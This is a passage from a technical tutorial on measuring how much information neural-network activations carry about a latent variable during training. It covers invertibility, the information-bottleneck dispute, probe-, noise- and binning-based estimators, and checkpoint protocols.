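The two are therefore equal, whether or not the network is trained. If sequences from 64 Markov chains provide 5.4 bits about which chain produced them, the activations of a randomly initialized network also contain 5.4 bits, or 90% of log K.

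If the measured fraction still rises during training by more than sampling error can explain, step 2 may have been false at first, and the network learned to separate inputs that it used to merge. Otherwise, the researcher has measured something other than exact information, by adding noise, rounding the activations or using a probe that cannot undo f.

Step 2 is the premise that needs support. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for the activations at the last position of a standard transformer language model. For any two different prompts, the distance between their activations is a function of the weights. If every component of the network is smooth enough, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first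 case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activations. The paper also shows that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume onto a set without volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

They then looked for collisions in real models, whose numbers have finite precision. They compared the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. In GPT-2 Small, they also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, using the activations at every position of one layer. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone remains an open problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to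 a model's next-token probabilities.

Untrained networks can seem uninformative even when they preserve all the information in their input. In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (2023), a LessWrong post, johnswentworth hypothesized that a randomly initialized network throws away nearly all information. Erik Jenner replied with a counterexample in which every layer has the same width and an invertible activation function. Random weight matrices are then invertible with probability one, so the network loses no information. Jenner suggested that untrained networks lack information in an easily usable form, and johnswentworth agreed that this was probably right.

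The argument also affects the earlier account of the networks that build task vectors. Their first-layer activations at the last position depend almost entirely on the last two states. But ordinary attention gives every earlier position at least a tiny weight, so in exact arithmetic these activations may already identify the whole sequence. If so, the steep rise from the first layer to the second is a rise in the information that remains when precision is realistically limited.

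### When the premise fails

Merging inputs loses information about Z only if the merged inputs imply different probabilities for the classes. This can happen in three common ways.

A narrow layer can merge continuous inputs. If X is a point in a plane and R is a single weighted sum of its coordinates, all the points on a line give the same R, and any variation of Z along that line is lost. But Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if the activation function always increases, as tanh does, almost all choices of weights keep a finite set of inputs distinct, even when deeper layers have fewer units.

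Dead units are a problem with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. All the inputs that switch off a whole layer produce the same vector of zeros. With random weights and no biases, the probability that a given input switches off every unit is 1/8 in a layer of three and about one in a million in a layer of 20. Most transformers also carry each layer's input forward past these units, so a dead unit does less damage there.

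Averaging vectors over positions can discard the order of the symbols. Suppose Z determines whether the sequence is 0011 or 1100, and R is the average of four vectors that each depend only on the symbol at their own position. The two sequences give the same average, so R contains none of the input's 1 bit of information about Z. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover such averages.

For the task vectors, averaging loses almost no information about the chain. The probability of a sequence under a Markov chain depends only on its first state and on how often each transition occurs, so the order of the transitions adds no information about the chain. The average generally determines the counts, even though there are 100 possible pairs of states and the average has only 64 dimensions, because the counts are whole numbers with a known total.

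### A bit hidden in small numbers

Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and divide the interval into 16 equal parts. Z is 0 if X falls in an even-numbered part and 1 if it falls in an odd-numbered one, so H(Z) is 1 bit. A network multiplies the input by a small weight, giving R = 0.001X. Multiplying R by 1,000 recovers X, and therefore Z, so I(Z;R) is exactly 1 bit.

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to R leaves about 0.000007 bits of information, because each of the 16 parts is only 0.0000625 wide on the scale of R. The standard deviation of the noise is 160 times that width.

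Multiplying the first weight by 1,000 and dividing the following layer's weight by 1,000 leaves the network's output the same for every input. But R now equals X, each part is 0.0625 wide, and the same noise blurs only the boundaries between parts. The noisy information is 0.61 bits. At R = 10X it would be 0.96 bits.

Weights often grow during training, so mutual information measured with a fixed amount of noise can rise only because the activations have become larger. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, make the same point with a linear network with two weights. Adding noise also removes the invariance under invertible transformations that made mutual information attractive.

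### Infinite information about the input, at most log K about the class

In this example, R also determines X to infinitely many decimal places, so the exact I(X;R) is infinite, while I(Z;R) is 1 bit. I(X;R) is infinite for continuous inputs and many common activation functions. If X is one of N equally likely inputs and the network keeps them all distinct, I(X;R) is log N.

I(Z;R) cannot exceed log K, so the fraction of capacity avoids a common objection to information measurements in deterministic networks. That objection concerns I(X;R), where any finite estimate for a continuous input must be an artifact of the estimation method. Geiger considers it reasonable to estimate the information about a class label, given a suitable estimator and enough data.

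The invertibility argument also applies to the latent variable Z. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) calls exact information in such networks "vacuous" because it does not depend on the weights. For Z, the constant value is I(Z;X), which may be unknown and worth estimating, but it is a property of the data, not the network.

### The information-plane dispute

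Most of these points came from a dispute about how networks learn. The information bottleneck theory introduced earlier also holds that a good representation discards any input information that doesn't help predict the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the theory on small tanh networks with 4,096 equally likely inputs and a yes-or-no label (Z in our notation). The input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

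They plotted every layer as a point on an "information plane", with information about the input on the horizontal axis and information about the label on the vertical axis. They calculated both using the 30 bins per unit, and repeated the training 50 times from different random weights.

The points moved in two phases. In the first, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called fitting, the layers gained information about the label for a few hundred passes through the training data. In the second, which they called compression, the layers lost information about the input over thousands more passes. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, and believed compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

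Exact information could not have changed this way, because for almost all weights, each hidden layer of such a network has exactly 12 bits of information about the input and 0.99 bits about the label throughout training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of this problem. They wrote that the invariance of mutual information "comes with a high cost", proposed adding small amounts of noise to fix it, and noted that even with random weights, the lower layers keep most of the information.

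Saxe and colleagues first published their reply in 2018. They reproduced the two phases with the original code, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU.

When a single tanh unit has a small weight, its outputs stay near zero and fall into a few central bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or +1, so two bins hold almost all of them and the measured information about the input falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins as its weight grows. Even for tanh, Saxe and colleagues made compression disappear in most layers by using narrower bins near −1 and +1. With bins as fine as the computer's precision, the measured information stayed at 12 bits in most layers.

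The tanh networks still compressed when trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness proposed as the cause of compression. Compression also did not consistently accompany good performance on new data. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks performed well without compressing.

One of the paper's experiments supports a weaker version of the theory. It used a linear network with 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not, and measured information with added noise. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant inputs grew. The total did not fall, so a plot of I(X;R) alone would not have shown this decrease in irrelevant information.

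In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) disagreed with the claim about activation functions. They adapted the bins and the noise to the activations during training and found that networks could compress without saturating units. The amount of compression varied greatly between random initializations, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data.

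Goldfeld and colleagues explained what the binned curves had been measuring. They added noise to every hidden unit during both training and testing, which made the exact information finite and dependent on the weights. In their simplest example, one tanh unit receives the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other. With noise of 0.01, the information about the input rises as the four outputs move apart, then falls in two steps as the three outputs of the first class converge on the same value. With much more noise, those three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information rises as the two classes separate and does not fall afterwards. The same movement of the activations therefore shows compression at one noise level and none at another.

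If the four inputs are equally likely, the information about the input falls from 2 bits to 0.81 bits. The information about the class stays at 0.81 bits because the merged inputs all belong to the same class.

In larger networks, both the information and the binned measure fell when activations from the same class clustered together and rose when they spread out. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments had measured clustering. When they used a training method that prevented tight clusters, compression almost disappeared and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the method.

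Binning can miss clustering when a layer has many units. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. The measured information still stayed close to its maximum in every layer throughout training, because nearly every image had its own pattern of bins. When they measured distances between activations, however, they found that images of the same digit had moved closer together than images of different digits.

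The clustering explanation fits most of the evidence. It also covers the vertical axis, the measured information about the label, which matters more for the fraction of capacity. This measurement rises when clusters of different classes fall into different bins. Such measurements can be far from the truth. In an example from Geiger, a noise-based estimate put the label information in a digit classifier's last layer at about 1 bit, although the classifier was 96.93% accurate. For ten equally likely digits, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits by Fano's inequality.

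Some networks compute with rounded activations, so their information can change during training without measurement noise. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculated this information exactly. Information about the label rose in the hidden layers with both tanh and ReLU. Compression occurred only in the last hidden layer with tanh and in no hidden layer with ReLU, and sufficiently wide networks lost no information even at low precision. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, describes the overall evidence on compression as inconsistent.

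### Three ways to make the question well posed

To learn about the network rather than its input, a researcher has to decide which differences between activations count. Adding noise, limiting the probe and quantizing the activations are three ways to do this. All of them process R further, so their true values cannot exceed I(Z;R) or the ceiling I(Z;X). They give very different results for the 16-part example:

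| Measure | R = 0.001X | R = X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.000007 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 30 equal bins from −1 to 1 | 0 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 32 equal bins from −1 to 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear probe | 0.008 bits | 0.008 bits |

The two extra bins matter so much because 32 bins line up exactly with the 16 parts, while with 30 bins, every bin that contains data straddles a boundary. The linear probe gives the same result at both scales because its weight can grow to compensate. It does badly because the classes alternate 16 times and a linear probe can use only one threshold. A probe that could represent all 16 parts would recover the full bit.

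**Adding noise** measures how much information about Z survives a disturbance of a given size. The noise level is easiest to justify if the network can tolerate it. Goldfeld and colleagues found that their digit classifier made about 50 errors with no noise or with noise of 0.05 or 0.1, but 86 with noise of 0.2 and 2,200 with noise of 0.5. Adding noise only for the analysis can also produce apparent violations of the data processing inequality between layers. The noise added to one layer never reaches the next, so the measured information about Z can be higher in a later layer than in an earlier one.

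Scaling the noise to the spread of the activations at each checkpoint keeps uniform weight growth from raising the curve. But if the whole layer shares one scale, a single large activation unrelated to Z can set the noise level for all the others.

We can measure usable information by limiting the probe to a chosen family. If that family contains all linear probes, rescaling or rotating the activations doesn't change the measurement. A penalty on large weights makes the measurement depend on scale again, because a probe on 0.001X needs weights 1,000 times larger than a probe on X to make the same predictions.

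**Quantizing** R into cells measures how much information R's cell carries about Z. If the network itself computes with those cells, the result is exact and the researcher has no bins to choose. Otherwise, the choice of bins is part of the definition of the measured quantity, so bins that adapt to the activations at each checkpoint measure something different from fixed bins.

| Method | What the fraction measures | Choices to report |
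| --- | --- | --- |
| Added noise | Share of log K that survives the noise | Shape and size of the noise, whether it scales with R, whether the network runs with it |
| Limited probe | Share of log K that the probe family can read | Family, penalty on weights, scaling of R, amount of training data |
| Quantization | Share of log K that the cells preserve | Number and edges of the bins, whether they are fixed, whether the network uses them |

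A fixed family of probes without a strong weight penalty is usually the easiest choice to defend for tracking one network through training, because growth in the network's weights cannot by itself raise the probes' score. Adding noise is better when the activations will actually be disturbed by a known amount, such as by rounding to fewer digits in storage.

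## Following the fraction over training

Each estimate of the fraction describes one set of weights, so estimates from a series of checkpoints can show when the information about Z becomes readable, but only if everything else in the measurement stays the same.

### A protocol for checkpoints

1. Choose evaluation sequences with known Z that the network never trains on, and run the same ones through every checkpoint.
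2. Use one estimator throughout, with the same layer, position, probe family, amount of probe training and preprocessing.
3. Measure the network at step 0, before any training, as a baseline.
4. Save checkpoints densely at the start, when most quantities change fastest.
5. Repeat the training run from several random seeds and plot each run separately.
6. Plot the network's performance on its own task against the same horizontal axis.

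Reusing the same test sequences at every checkpoint makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the probe's loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits across sequences, and the losses at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9. With 10,000 test sequences, the standard error of the change in information is 0.007 bits if the sequences are reused and 0.021 bits if each checkpoint uses fresh ones.

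Using one estimator means retraining the probe at each checkpoint with the same procedure, because the directions that carry Z can rotate during training without any loss of information. A probe trained on the final checkpoint and applied to earlier ones would measure how closely the earlier code resembles the final one.

Measuring the fraction throughout training takes a lot of compute. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) argues that a method for studying training should ideally be fast enough to run at every step, but probes rarely are. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) used about 146 of its 231 GPU-hours on linear probes, and estimates that 30 would have been enough to probe the checkpoints that mattered. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that.

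The early checkpoints and the baseline are the easiest parts to neglect. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) began with public checkpoints of BERT models, the first saved after 20,000 training steps. Many probe scores were already close to their final values by then, so they retrained the models from the same initial weights and saved 29 earlier checkpoints. At step 0, their probes for parts of speech and for coreference (which words refer to the same thing) already scored above 60% on F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The probes had probably memorized the random but fixed vectors of individual words.

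### Recognizing chains and counting transitions

Gibson and colleagues followed the fraction itself. Z is which of K fixed Markov chains produced the sequence, and R is the task vector. At each checkpoint, they also compared the network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors, so they could tell which strategy the network was using:

| Strategy | Evidence taken from the sequence | Source of the prediction |
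| --- | --- | --- |
| Count states | Frequencies of single states | Those frequencies |
| Recognize the chain from states | Frequencies of single states | A stored transition table |
| Recognize the chain from pairs | Frequencies of neighbouring pairs | A stored transition table |
| Count pairs | Frequencies of neighbouring pairs | Whatever followed the current state earlier in the sequence |

The two counting strategies also work on chains that the network has never seen, but the two recognition strategies do not.

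Every network starts by counting states. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then learns to recognize the chain, at first from states and gradually from pairs. With more chains, it switches abruptly to counting pairs. Up to about 7,000 chains, a network that counts pairs eventually starts recognizing chains instead if training continues long enough. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect it to count pairs indefinitely. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating the time networks spend counting pairs, which grows steeply with K. Extrapolating from the share of chains that networks memorize gives about 5,000.

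The two thresholds seem to have different causes. The lower one depends on which strategy develops first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of attention to the previous state, which the network needs for counting pairs, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the true identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

They studied the upper threshold in a simplified network that can only average pair vectors and decode the result. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. The main limit therefore seems to be turning task vectors into the right predictions rather than telling the chains apart. A network could fail to memorize 10,000 chains even though its task vectors carried nearly all of log K.

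### Calculating the information in the task vector

The task vector after n pairs of neighbouring states is approximately

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

where λ is the vector that the first layer assigns to a pair. This function must be nonlinear. If λ were a sum of one vector for each state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and the information about transitions would be lost. The first layer's feedforward block, a small network that processes each position separately, supplies the nonlinearity.

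At each checkpoint, Gibson and colleagues estimated the information as follows:

1. Feed the network all 100 possible two-state sequences and record the output of the first feedforward block at the second state. These vectors form the columns of a matrix E.
2. Keep the principal components that hold 90% of the variance. This left at most 32 dimensions at every checkpoint for the values of K they plotted.
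3. For each chain k, calculate the probability of every pair from its transition table, giving a vector p of 100 probabilities.
4. Describe the chain's task vectors by a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean} = E\,p, \qquad \text{covariance} = \frac{1}{N}\,E\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)\,E^{\top}$$

where N is the sequence length, set to 128.

5. Estimate the entropy of the mixture of all K Gaussians from 1,000 random samples, subtract the average entropy of the individual Gaussians, and divide by log2 K.

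The fraction rises towards 1 during training, as a two-dimensional plot of the task vectors changes from diffuse clouds to separate clusters, one for each chain. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers build the task vector specifically to distinguish chains.

The input ceiling is high enough here to allow a fraction near 1. The transition probabilities out of each state are drawn uniformly from all possible distributions over ten states, so each observed transition favours the true chain over a given wrong one by 0.9 nats on average, or 1.3 bits. Over 127 transitions this adds up to about 165 bits, far more than the 12 bits needed to identify one of 4,096 chains. A fraction well below 1 would therefore reflect a limitation of the network or the estimator.

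These chains have fairly similar state frequencies, so the frequencies only partly identify the chain. By a rough Gaussian calculation, the frequencies in 128 states give about 5 bits of information about it. With 128 chains, log2 K is 7 bits, so a representation that contained only state frequencies would reach at most around 70% of that. A higher fraction requires information about pairs of states.

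### How far to trust the curve

Unlike estimates that use binning or added fixed noise, this one doesn't change when all the pair vectors are rescaled, so uniform growth of the activations cannot have produced the rise.

However, the procedure never measures a task vector from a full sequence. This matters most early in training, when the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence instead of picking out the previous state. That average gives the previous state half the weight in a two-state sequence, but less than 1% in a sequence of 128 states. So the recorded pair vectors can contain information about transitions that the network hardly extracts from real sequences at that stage. If so, the curve starts too high, and the true rise is steeper.

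The formula also assumes that the second attention layer averages evenly over the sequence. This fits a network that recognizes chains from pairs, but not one that counts pairs, which uses the layer to find earlier occurrences of the current state.

A smaller problem is the covariance, which treats the pairs as independent draws. In a real sequence, the number of times the chain enters a state can differ from the number of times it leaves by at most one. With 128 independent draws, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 5 for a typical state. The Gaussians therefore include variation that real sequences lack, and the overall error could be positive or negative.

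Reducing the dimensions can also distort the estimate. Gibson and colleagues left the 64-chain network out of the plot because its estimated information fell late in training, when the number of principal components dropped. They think this fall is probably an artefact of how they estimated the pair vectors. The 90% rule could contribute. Suppose the vectors vary equally in ten directions, so the rule keeps nine. If the variance in one direction then grows a hundredfold, that direction alone accounts for 92% of the total, and the rule discards the other nine. The estimate may then collapse even though the network has lost no information. Keeping a fixed number of components prevents sudden changes in dimension, and repeating the analysis with more components shows whether the discarded directions matter.

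Training a probe on task vectors from full sequences at every checkpoint, and evaluating it on held-out data, would avoid most of these problems. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders on real task vectors, but only at the end of training, and they did so to test whether the vectors represent the probable identity of the chain or the transition frequencies of the sequence.

They trained one decoder for the chain's identity and one for transition frequencies. They then compared each decoder's loss on the network's task vectors with its loss on vectors optimized for the same target and on vectors optimized for the other target. For sufficiently small K, the chain's identity was easier to decode from the task vectors than from vectors optimized for transition frequencies. Transition frequencies, however, were always harder to decode from the task vectors than from vectors optimized for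 identity. This is fairly strong evidence that the network encodes the chain and doesn't just store a summary of the sequence.

Mutual information could not have settled this question, because a fraction near 1 is compatible with both memorizing and generalizing. A vector that stored every transition frequency would also identify the chain and have a fraction near 1. In the stripped-down network, a task vector with about 100 dimensions can even support good predictions for new chains if training included enough different ones. To distinguish memorizing from generalizing, the behavioural plot needs separate curves for the loss on training chains and on new chains.

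Gibson and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on the task vector. In a network trained on 128 chains, they replaced the task vector for one sequence with the task vector from a sequence produced by another chain. The network then predicted the next state using the other chain's transition table.

### Description length over two million steps

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues earlier followed nine language tasks, from parts of speech to question answering, across two million training steps, using five random seeds. They trained linear probes on a weighted mixture of all the layers. They mainly measured description length, in the version that counts the bits needed to send both the probe and the labels, and reported it as a percentage of the untrained network's length.

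This percentage is relative to the initial description length, not to log K. Suppose there are 16 equally likely labels, so log K is 4 bits, and encoding each label takes 2 bits with the untrained network and 0.5 bits with the trained one. The description length has fallen to 25% of its initial value. The lower bound on the information has risen from 2 to 3.5 bits, or from 50% to 87.5% of log K.

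Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training. The F1 score for parts of speech then levelled off, but the description length kept falling. Description length also falls when the probe becomes simpler or assigns higher probability to the right labels, so the later gains may come mostly from the information becoming easier to extract.

The same contrast is starker in question answering. The linear probe's F1 score stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing for most of training, but the description length still shortened. Someone looking only at F1 could conclude that the network had learned almost nothing relevant to the task.

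The information also moved between layers. Early in training, the nine tasks used similar layers. Later, topic classification shifted towards the lower layers, while sentiment and logical inference shifted towards the upper ones. A curve for one fixed layer could therefore fall because the information had become easier to read in another layer. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues avoided this by fitting the probe's mixture of layers at each checkpoint, but their curve doesn't show which layer caused a change.

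### Correct answers in the activations before the output

A common claim is that a network in training represents an answer before it can give it. Billa tested this with transformers of 405,000 to 151 million parameters trained on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and arithmetic. At each checkpoint of every model except the largest, a linear probe predicted the correct next character of the answer from the final layer's activations. At the last checkpoint before a model got half its answers right, the probe was already much more accurate than the model on every task.

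However, the model's answer counts only if every character is correct, while the probe gets credit for each correct character. The table gives the results for the smallest model at medium difficulty. The last column shows how many complete answers the probe would get right if its errors at different characters were independent.

| Task | Model, complete answers | Probe, single characters | Probe, complete answers if errors are independent |
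| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy five digits | 0% | 81% | 35% |
| Reverse five digits | 2% | 83% | 39% |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | 42% (three digits) to 56% (two digits) |
| Multiply a one-digit by a two-digit number | 44% | 76% | 44% (three digits) to 58% (two digits) |

For addition and multiplication, the difference in scoring could explain most of the gap. For copying and reversing, a large gap remains.

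Spelling could explain most of the probe's 94% on comparing two numbers, which looks like the most impressive result next to the model's 49%. The answer is almost always LESS or GREATER, spelled out one letter at a time, so the first letter determines the rest. A probe that guessed the first letter at random and got the rest right would score 91%. For parity, where the answer is ODD or EVEN, the same strategy would score 86%, and the actual probe scored 87%. Billa notes that probes on comparison also score highly on a network with random weights.

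A fairer test would compare the probe with the model's own accuracy on each character, given the correct preceding characters, and subtract the probe's score at step 0. The experiment shows that some of the eight tasks become decodable before the model can perform them, but not that all of them do.

Billa also tracked the effective number of dimensions of the activations, a measure that does not use the answers. It fell sharply within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task and then recovered. On the hard tasks, the low point always came before the model learned the task. This is limited evidence for an early warning, because a fall at the start of training will precede anything learned later. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the depth of the fall did not predict which task the model would learn first.

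### Curves that fall

Training can also make a variable harder to decode. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to predict the moves of agents on a small grid. Each agent visited coloured squares in a particular order, and the training data did not include its current subgoal, Z. There were four subgoals, so Z carries at most 2 bits.

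The accuracy of linear probes, averaged over ten seeds, rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the middle layers of networks trained for 16,000 to 256,000 steps. Near the output, accuracy declined once training went beyond 100,000 steps.

The networks were not getting worse. In a separate test, Kobayashi and colleagues steered them towards chosen subgoals by adding a linear controller to a middle layer. The longer the original training had lasted, the better the steered networks generally did on new, longer tasks. One plausible explanation is that the last layer only has to select the next move, so the network can merge two subgoals there if they call for the same move, without making its predictions worse.

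These accuracies only loosely constrain the fraction of log K. For four equally likely subgoals, Fano's inequality implies only that 50% probe accuracy requires at least 0.21 bits of mutual information, or 10% of the maximum. Each accuracy is also an average over all the steps of each path, including the first few, when the agent's moves fit several subgoals. The input ceiling may be low at those steps, and Kobayashi and colleagues do not calculate it.

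In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) report a different kind of fall, across the layers of a network. Their method, InfoRidge, estimates the mutual information between the last position's activations and the embedding of the correct next token, at each layer and at several points in training. The estimate typically rises through the early and middle layers, peaks before the last layer, and then declines. They interpret the peak as where the network holds knowledge that generalizes, and the decline as a shift towards memorization.

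In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to continue arithmetic sequences that wrap around after 13 values, and then faced sequences with other wrapping points. The accuracies below come from reading the answer directly from each layer:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar wrapping point | Accuracy, new wrapping points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79% | 53% |
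| 12 | 0.019 | 93% | 50% |

The small loss of accuracy on new wrapping points supports their interpretation, but the collapse in estimated information does not. The familiar sequences have 13 equally likely answers, so 93% accuracy requires at least 3.1 bits, and the true information in layer 12 cannot be close to zero.

The estimation method can produce such a number. Chang and colleagues scale all vectors to length 1, calculate the similarity of every pair of examples as e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their vectors, and compute an entropy from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. Suppose each of the 13 answers has its own activation vector, so the activations identify the answer perfectly. The exact information is then log 13, or 2.56 nats. If the 13 vectors are at right angles to each other, and the embeddings of the answers are too, the method gives 1.77 nats. If the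 activation vectors instead point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, it gives only 0.07 nats.

The curve measures how widely the activations vary with the answers. A narrow spread in layer 12 could therefore make the curve collapse without any loss of information. Testing probes for layers 10 and 12 on held-out data would show whether the decline reflects a real loss.

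### From a curve to a mechanism

A rising fraction has several possible causes, and the curve alone cannot separate them. Each calls for a different extra measurement at the same checkpoints:

| Possible cause of the rise | Extra measurement | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New information reaches this position | A much stronger probe on the same activations | The stronger probe's curve rises too |
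| The same information becomes easier to read | The same stronger probe | The stronger probe's curve is already high and stays nearly flat |
| The activations become larger | Rescale them to a constant spread | The rise disappears |
| The preprocessing keeps more dimensions | Hold the number of components constant | The rise shrinks or disappears |

Suppose a linear probe rises from 20% to 80% of log K while a probe with two hidden layers rises from 75% to 85%. The stronger probe could extract most of the information from the start, so training has mainly made the information easier for a linear probe to extract. If both probes start near 5% and end near 80%, new information has probably reached the position. Probing other positions in the previous layer can then show whether attention brought it from there.

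Neither result is conclusive, because the stronger probe may also have missed information that was present early on. Repeating the measurement with more probe training data or a different kind of strong probe is a useful second check. The invertibility argument implies that a perfect probe on a whole layer would usually measure the same fraction throughout training, so "new information" has to mean information that a specified class of probes could not extract before, or that was not previously available at one position.

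Rescaling a whole layer by one factor corrects for growth in activations only when that growth is uniform. A linear probe without a strong weight penalty is a better check, because growth alone cannot raise its score. If the probe's score rises over training along with a mutual information estimate that uses binning or added noise, larger activations are probably not the whole explanation.

### Abrupt and gradual changes

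Averaging can make the shape of a curve misleading. It can produce a sudden jump, which suggests that a new mechanism has formed, or a slow rise, which suggests gradual refinement, even when that is not what happened.

Averaging over seeds can make sudden jumps look gradual. Suppose the fraction jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of five runs, but at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000. The average rises in five increments of 0.16 and looks almost gradual. In Billa's experiments, the point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds.

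Near a threshold, an average over networks may not describe any individual network. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains. Some began counting pairs early, and the others still had not after 50,000 steps. Few if any were in between, so an average over the 64 would wrongly suggest a network that half-counts pairs.

One remedy is to shift the runs so that their transitions line up before averaging. But aligning noisy curves where each first crosses a threshold can create a small jump in the average at that point, even if every underlying curve is smooth. It therefore helps to check a second quantity that wasn't used for the alignment. Gibson and colleagues aligned their runs by the number of chains at which a measure of attention crossed a threshold, and found that the loss on new chains also dropped sharply at that point.

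Averaging over classes hides jumps in the same way. If a network learns to recognize 64 chains one at a time, each suddenly, the overall fraction rises smoothly. Plotting the probe's cross-entropy for each chain would show the separate jumps. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in their F1 scores, where the average for each task combined classes that had stopped improving with classes that had not. After 10,000 steps, most parts of speech had stopped improving but nouns had not, and among named entities, the names of people and organizations kept improving for longest.

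Strict scoring, by contrast, makes gradual progress look sudden because it gives credit only for complete answers. If a model must get eight characters right and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy on each character from 60% to 80% raises its score from 2% to 17%, and going from 80% to 95% raises it from 17% to 66%. In Billa's data, the log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%.

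Smoothing over time can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the fraction and the behavioural score both jump at step 10,000, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps. With a centred average over five checkpoints, the smoothed fraction starts to rise at step 8,000. If the behavioural curve is unsmoothed, the fraction seems to rise 2,000 steps before the behavioural score. Claims about timing should use raw values, and they can't be more precise than the gap between checkpoints.

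Even with raw values, "information first" can result from comparing different scales. With 64 equally likely chains, a fraction of one half is compatible with an accuracy of only 12.5%, so the fraction can pass 50% long before accuracy does, even if both describe the same readout. A researcher can make the comparison fair by measuring the behaviour in bits too. If the network's task is to name Z, this means applying the probe formula to the network's own probabilities for the K answers. If the probe's curve still rises clearly before the network's, and the untrained baseline doesn't explain the difference, then the information was readable before it appeared in the network's answers.

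## Whether the network uses the information

Even a fraction near 1 doesn't show that the network's output depends on Z. R may encode a different variable that usually agrees with Z, or later layers may not use the part of R that carries Z.

### Correlated variables

For sentences that begin like "The boy with the keys", let Z be the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject and W the number of the noun nearest the verb. Suppose both are evenly split between singular and plural and agree 90% of the time. If R encodes W perfectly and nothing else, I(Z;R) is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. The fraction for Z is then 53%, although the network has no representation of the subject's number.

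Conditional mutual information corrects for this. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about Z from seeing R, for someone who already knows W:

$$I(Z;R|W) = H(Z|W) - H(Z|R,W)$$

In the example, H(Z|W) is 0.47 bits, which is the most the conditional information can be. It reaches that maximum if R is a copy of Z. If R is a copy of W, all 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Z remain and the conditional information is zero.

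Subtracting I(Z;W) from I(Z;R) can give a different result from I(Z;R|W). Suppose Z and W are independent fair coins, and R is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither W nor R alone carries any information about Z, so the subtraction gives 0. But W and R together determine Z, so I(Z;R|W) is 1 bit.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) estimates the usable-information version of I(Z;R|W) with two probes. The first receives W and R, and the second receives W and a vector of zeros. The estimate is the second probe's cross-entropy minus the first's. Like any difference between two probe scores, it can be too high or too low. If W has only a few values, a researcher can calculate H(Z|W) from counts and use it in place of the second probe's cross-entropy. The expected result is then a lower bound on I(Z;R|W), apart from the small error in the counts.

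They used the method to test whether ELMo's first layer scored better than the second on parts of speech only because word identity is easier to read there. W was the word's vector without any context. When they scored each layer separately and subtracted the score for W, the first layer got 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so word identity accounted for roughly half of the first layer's lead.

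Conditioning works only for variables that the researcher thinks of and can label. It also depends on the cases where Z and W disagree, and if they agree 99% of the time, a test set of 10,000 examples contains only about 100 of them.

### Information that the network ignores

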